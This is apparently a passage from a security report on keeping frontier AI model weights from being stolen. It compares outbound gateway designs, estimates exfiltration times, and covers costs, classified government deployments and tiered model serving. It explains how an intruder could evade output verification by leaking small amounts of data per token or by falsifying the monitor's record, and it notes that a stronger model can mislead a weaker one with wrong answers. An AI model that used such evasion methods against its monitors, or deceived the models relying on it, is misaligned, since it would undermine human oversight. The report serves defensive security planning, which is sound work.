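| Physical media only | Can't serve the public | About a day, on one drive |

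The times for output verification assume that the intruder wants to stay hidden and so leaks only 0.085 bits per token, the most the verifier allowed in the Qwen3-30B-A3B tests. An intruder who doesn't mind setting off alarms can send raw pieces of the model at the full speed of the cap, so the theft takes as long as with the capped link alone unless staff close the gateway first. It also takes that long if the recorder runs on the boundary host, because the intruder can then falsify the record.

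The diode design does badly here because a fast diode doesn't limit how much data leaves. It does much better if the guard still works and the intruder controls only machines inside. If the guard accepts answers only as token numbers, stealing the full model takes 4.5 days through the public service and 455 days through the internal one. Compressing the model shortens these times to 6.8 hours and 28 days. A laboratory that chooses diodes should give the outgoing one a slow transmitter, so that theft takes at least as long as it would over the capped link.

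With physical media, the intruder has to write the weights to a drive that staff believe contains something else, and an accomplice has to receive the drive. This takes more people and more luck than a network theft, but one drive is enough to carry out all the weights.

### Effects on monitoring and daily work

The delays in the next table come from earlier calculations, except the guard's, which is an estimate. The other columns are judgements, because no published trial seems to compare the five designs.

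| Design | What monitoring still shows after the takeover | Added delay | Effect on researchers | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software proxy | Little, unless a separate meter counts the traffic | Milliseconds | Almost none | A software flaw or a stolen administrator account |
| Hardware-capped link | The true volume, from the meter on the fibre | 36 milliseconds per answer at 1 Mbit/s; over two hours per gigabyte | Large files stay inside or leave on drives | A forgotten second exit, or a cap that managers raise as traffic grows |
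| Capped link with output verification | Volume, and sampled answers that fail the check | The same, if checks happen afterwards | Every software change also has to reach the verifier | Tolerances that staff loosen after too many false alarms |
| Two diodes with a guard | Volume, and a mismatch between what entered the guard and what left | Probably under a second; longer if a prompt gets lost | Each new kind of output needs a new rule | Rules that staff widen until free text passes |
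| Physical media only | Serial numbers, seals and signatures for each drive | About a day per delivery | No live use from outside | An unrecorded drive or a temporary cable |

The effect on researchers depends heavily on where they work. With one delivery a day, someone outside the isolated network who needs 50 rounds of trying and revising would wait 50 days. Someone at a desk inside it could do the same work in an afternoon and use the courier only for the final result. This is why Thiergart and colleagues extend their air-gapped network to remote offices.

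### Running costs

Guards and diodes come from a mature government market, but public information on what they cost to run is mostly qualitative. Throughput figures for approved guards don't seem to be public, so a laboratory would have to measure throughput itself, using its own message formats.

The manual alternative is slow. Moving data between unclassified and classified US systems often meant burning CDs by hand, according to Mohseni (2025) in *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*. In June 2025, Mohseni announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which provides networks for the US military, had approval to use a cross-domain product from Amazon Web Services (AWS) instead. The product mainly helps software development teams that need to move their software to the classified side.

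Customers can also rent a cross-domain transfer service. AWS's Diode service moves data between AWS clouds at different security levels. In its documentation, AWS describes maintaining one's own cross-domain system as "a costly endeavor". AWS has an interest in making that option look expensive, though the staffing burden is real. According to AWS's *Connecting Cloud-to-Cloud Infrastructure* (2020), Diode then existed solely to support the US government. AWS now marks that paper as historical, so a private laboratory would have to ask whether it can buy the service.

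Staff are probably the largest permanent cost. AWS says US citizens with security clearances support its Top Secret cloud around the clock. Keeping one post filled at all hours takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. A gateway that always needs two authorised people on duty therefore needs about ten, not counting the staff who review logs and repair guards.

Approval also takes time. AWS advertises partners that have cut the preparation for classified compliance from more than a year to a few months for commercial AI companies. Even if the claim is accurate, it covers only the preparation, and the accrediting authority still has to assess the system.

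### Commercial models on classified networks

Government use shows that a commercial model can run without a live connection to its developer. In 2024, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud isolated from the internet, and an executive told Fortune (2024) that no major language model had operated that way before.

Los Alamos National Laboratory took about seven months to get an OpenAI model running. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the deal on 30 January 2025, when the plan was to install o1 or a related model. On 28 August, the laboratory reported that it was using the newer o3. The weights arrived in briefcases, and a later model could arrive the same way. Much less public information is available about how results leave such networks, and moving results out is the harder problem for a gateway designer.

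The Pentagon's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how fast a customer with isolated networks can change models. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, Anthropic's Claude was at one point the only AI chatbot available on the Pentagon's classified networks, through other suppliers. In March, after a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports agreements with seven other companies on 1 May for the Impact Level 6 and 7 networks, which carry classified work. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) also lists Oracle. The Pentagon said it wanted to avoid depending on one supplier.

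Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* estimated that replacing a model on a classified network takes minutes but retraining its users takes much longer. The prediction about retraining seems to have held up. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He expected to finish by the end of that month, more than six months after the March decision.

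Security review causes delays even on unclassified systems. In June 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to launch on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform, in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It became available on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

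An anonymous official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns the unclassified platform. The official blamed missing features, including API access and the ability to build agents or connect the platform to email. A laboratory could offer all of these inside an isolated network, so the comparison is better evidence about the effects of restrictive software than about those of air gaps.

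These networks also have a different purpose from a laboratory's gateway. They mainly keep the government's secrets from leaving, though they also protect the developer's weights. The customer receives finished models and doesn't train new ones every day.

### How much isolation to adopt

The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to prepare an air-gapped network now so that they can adopt it quickly later. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make this possible by 2028 or 2029, with full protection within six months of a laboratory's decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months and says that, without extra effort, AI research will probably become automated before SL5 security exists.

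The argument for starting early is that a laboratory can change its software in weeks but can't quickly add shielded walls to a finished data centre or new security features to chips it has already bought. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

Even a six-month move to an air-gapped network would take much longer than the thefts in the table. A thief who can compress the model needs only 5.8 days on a 1 Mbit/s link. A laboratory that postpones isolation therefore needs a cap and working alarms in the meantime. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centres nor the laboratories secure enough to stop state attackers from stealing weights.

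RAND's design could be built sooner, but RAND recommends its diode-based facilities only for a few special uses. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, connects this approach with the Task Force's, proposing small government pilots that run models but don't train them. The pilots would test the technology and could take in a model found to be dangerous after training. Full-scale facilities would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

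Developers mainly object that a Weight Enclave would slow them down. Researchers change code many times a day, and each change in the enclave needs testing and a signature. Nevo accepts that there is a tradeoff but argues that preparing the tools doesn't slow anyone down, because nobody has to use them yet. This is convincing for research and design work, but less so for buildings, because money and engineers committed to an unused secure site aren't available for anything else.

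Competition strengthens the objection for any one company, because a laboratory that isolates its research when its rivals don't bears the delay alone. Nevo calls this a race to the bottom, and adds that companies bear only part of the harm from a theft. Both points suggest that laboratories left to choose for themselves will be less secure than society would want, and that a common requirement would disadvantage each company less than acting alone would. Thiergart and colleagues thank the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic for contributing to the draft, but say that such thanks don't imply endorsement, so the acknowledgement doesn't commit either company to adopting it.

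The case for isolation is strongest when the secrets to be protected take up little data, because a cap on outbound data that protects the weights for months would let a training method out in a fraction of a second. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues find that protecting such methods against the most capable states could require isolated facilities and limits on remote work, travel and communication. They leave each organisation to decide which methods justify these measures. A laboratory with a large secret lead might gain a lot from them, but they would do little for one whose methods are already widely known.

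### Which design fits which use

For internal research, the capped link is a good starting point. It barely slows normal questions and answers, and drives can carry the large files. If the answers are compressed, the cap can drop to 64 kbit/s, which gives the 90 days of protection calculated earlier. Output verification is worth adding because, at a million answers a day, it can check a large share of them.

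A cap alone gives a public service little protection, so the service also needs output verification. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends combining verification with limits on outgoing traffic and strong identity checks for privileged users. Even so, 59 days to exfiltrate a compressed model is a short time if the weights could do lasting harm. In that case, the laboratory has to reduce the numerical noise, serve fewer customers or keep that model off the public service.

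Diodes with a guard and a slow outgoing transmitter suit a finished model with a few users and fixed message formats, such as an emergency service. Physical media suit backups and transferring whole models. A software proxy alone is acceptable only for models whose theft the laboratory could tolerate.

### A weaker model outside and the strongest inside

The laboratory can serve the public a weaker model from an ordinary data centre and keep its strongest model in an enclave for its own researchers. The strongest model then needs only the internal cap, and the public service continues at full speed. The laboratory loses the revenue from customers who would pay for the better model.

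Thiergart and colleagues allow no publicly accessible systems in the SL5 Network, so this strict separation is the only version of the mixture that fits their draft. A laboratory that accepts less protection could forward difficult requests to the strong model. If the weaker model handles 99 per cent of a hundred million requests a day, the remaining million need no more bandwidth than the internal enclave does. With a 1 Mbit/s cap, stealing the uncompressed strong model would take 93 days instead of 22 hours.

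A more extreme version uses the twenty-questions method described earlier, so only yes-or-no answers leave the enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes layers in which stronger models have stricter limits and a weaker gateway model writes the text. At ten bits per request and a hundred million requests a day, 125 megabytes would leave each day, and stealing the compressed model would take 500 days.

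The method isn't good enough yet to replace full answers. It was tested on 34 competition mathematics problems that the large model, Opus, could solve and the small one, Haiku, had failed. Haiku got 7 per cent right when Opus answered its questions and 11 per cent when it answered them itself. Haiku's poor questions are part of the problem, since success on programming tasks rose from 38 to 52 per cent when Opus wrote the questions as well. Opus can also mislead Haiku with wrong answers. The method hasn't been tried on open-ended requests such as advice or creative writing.

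Rinberg and colleagues also point out that layers help only if danger increases with capability. If the model outside is already strong enough to do serious harm, a thief can take that one, so the laboratory has to protect both.
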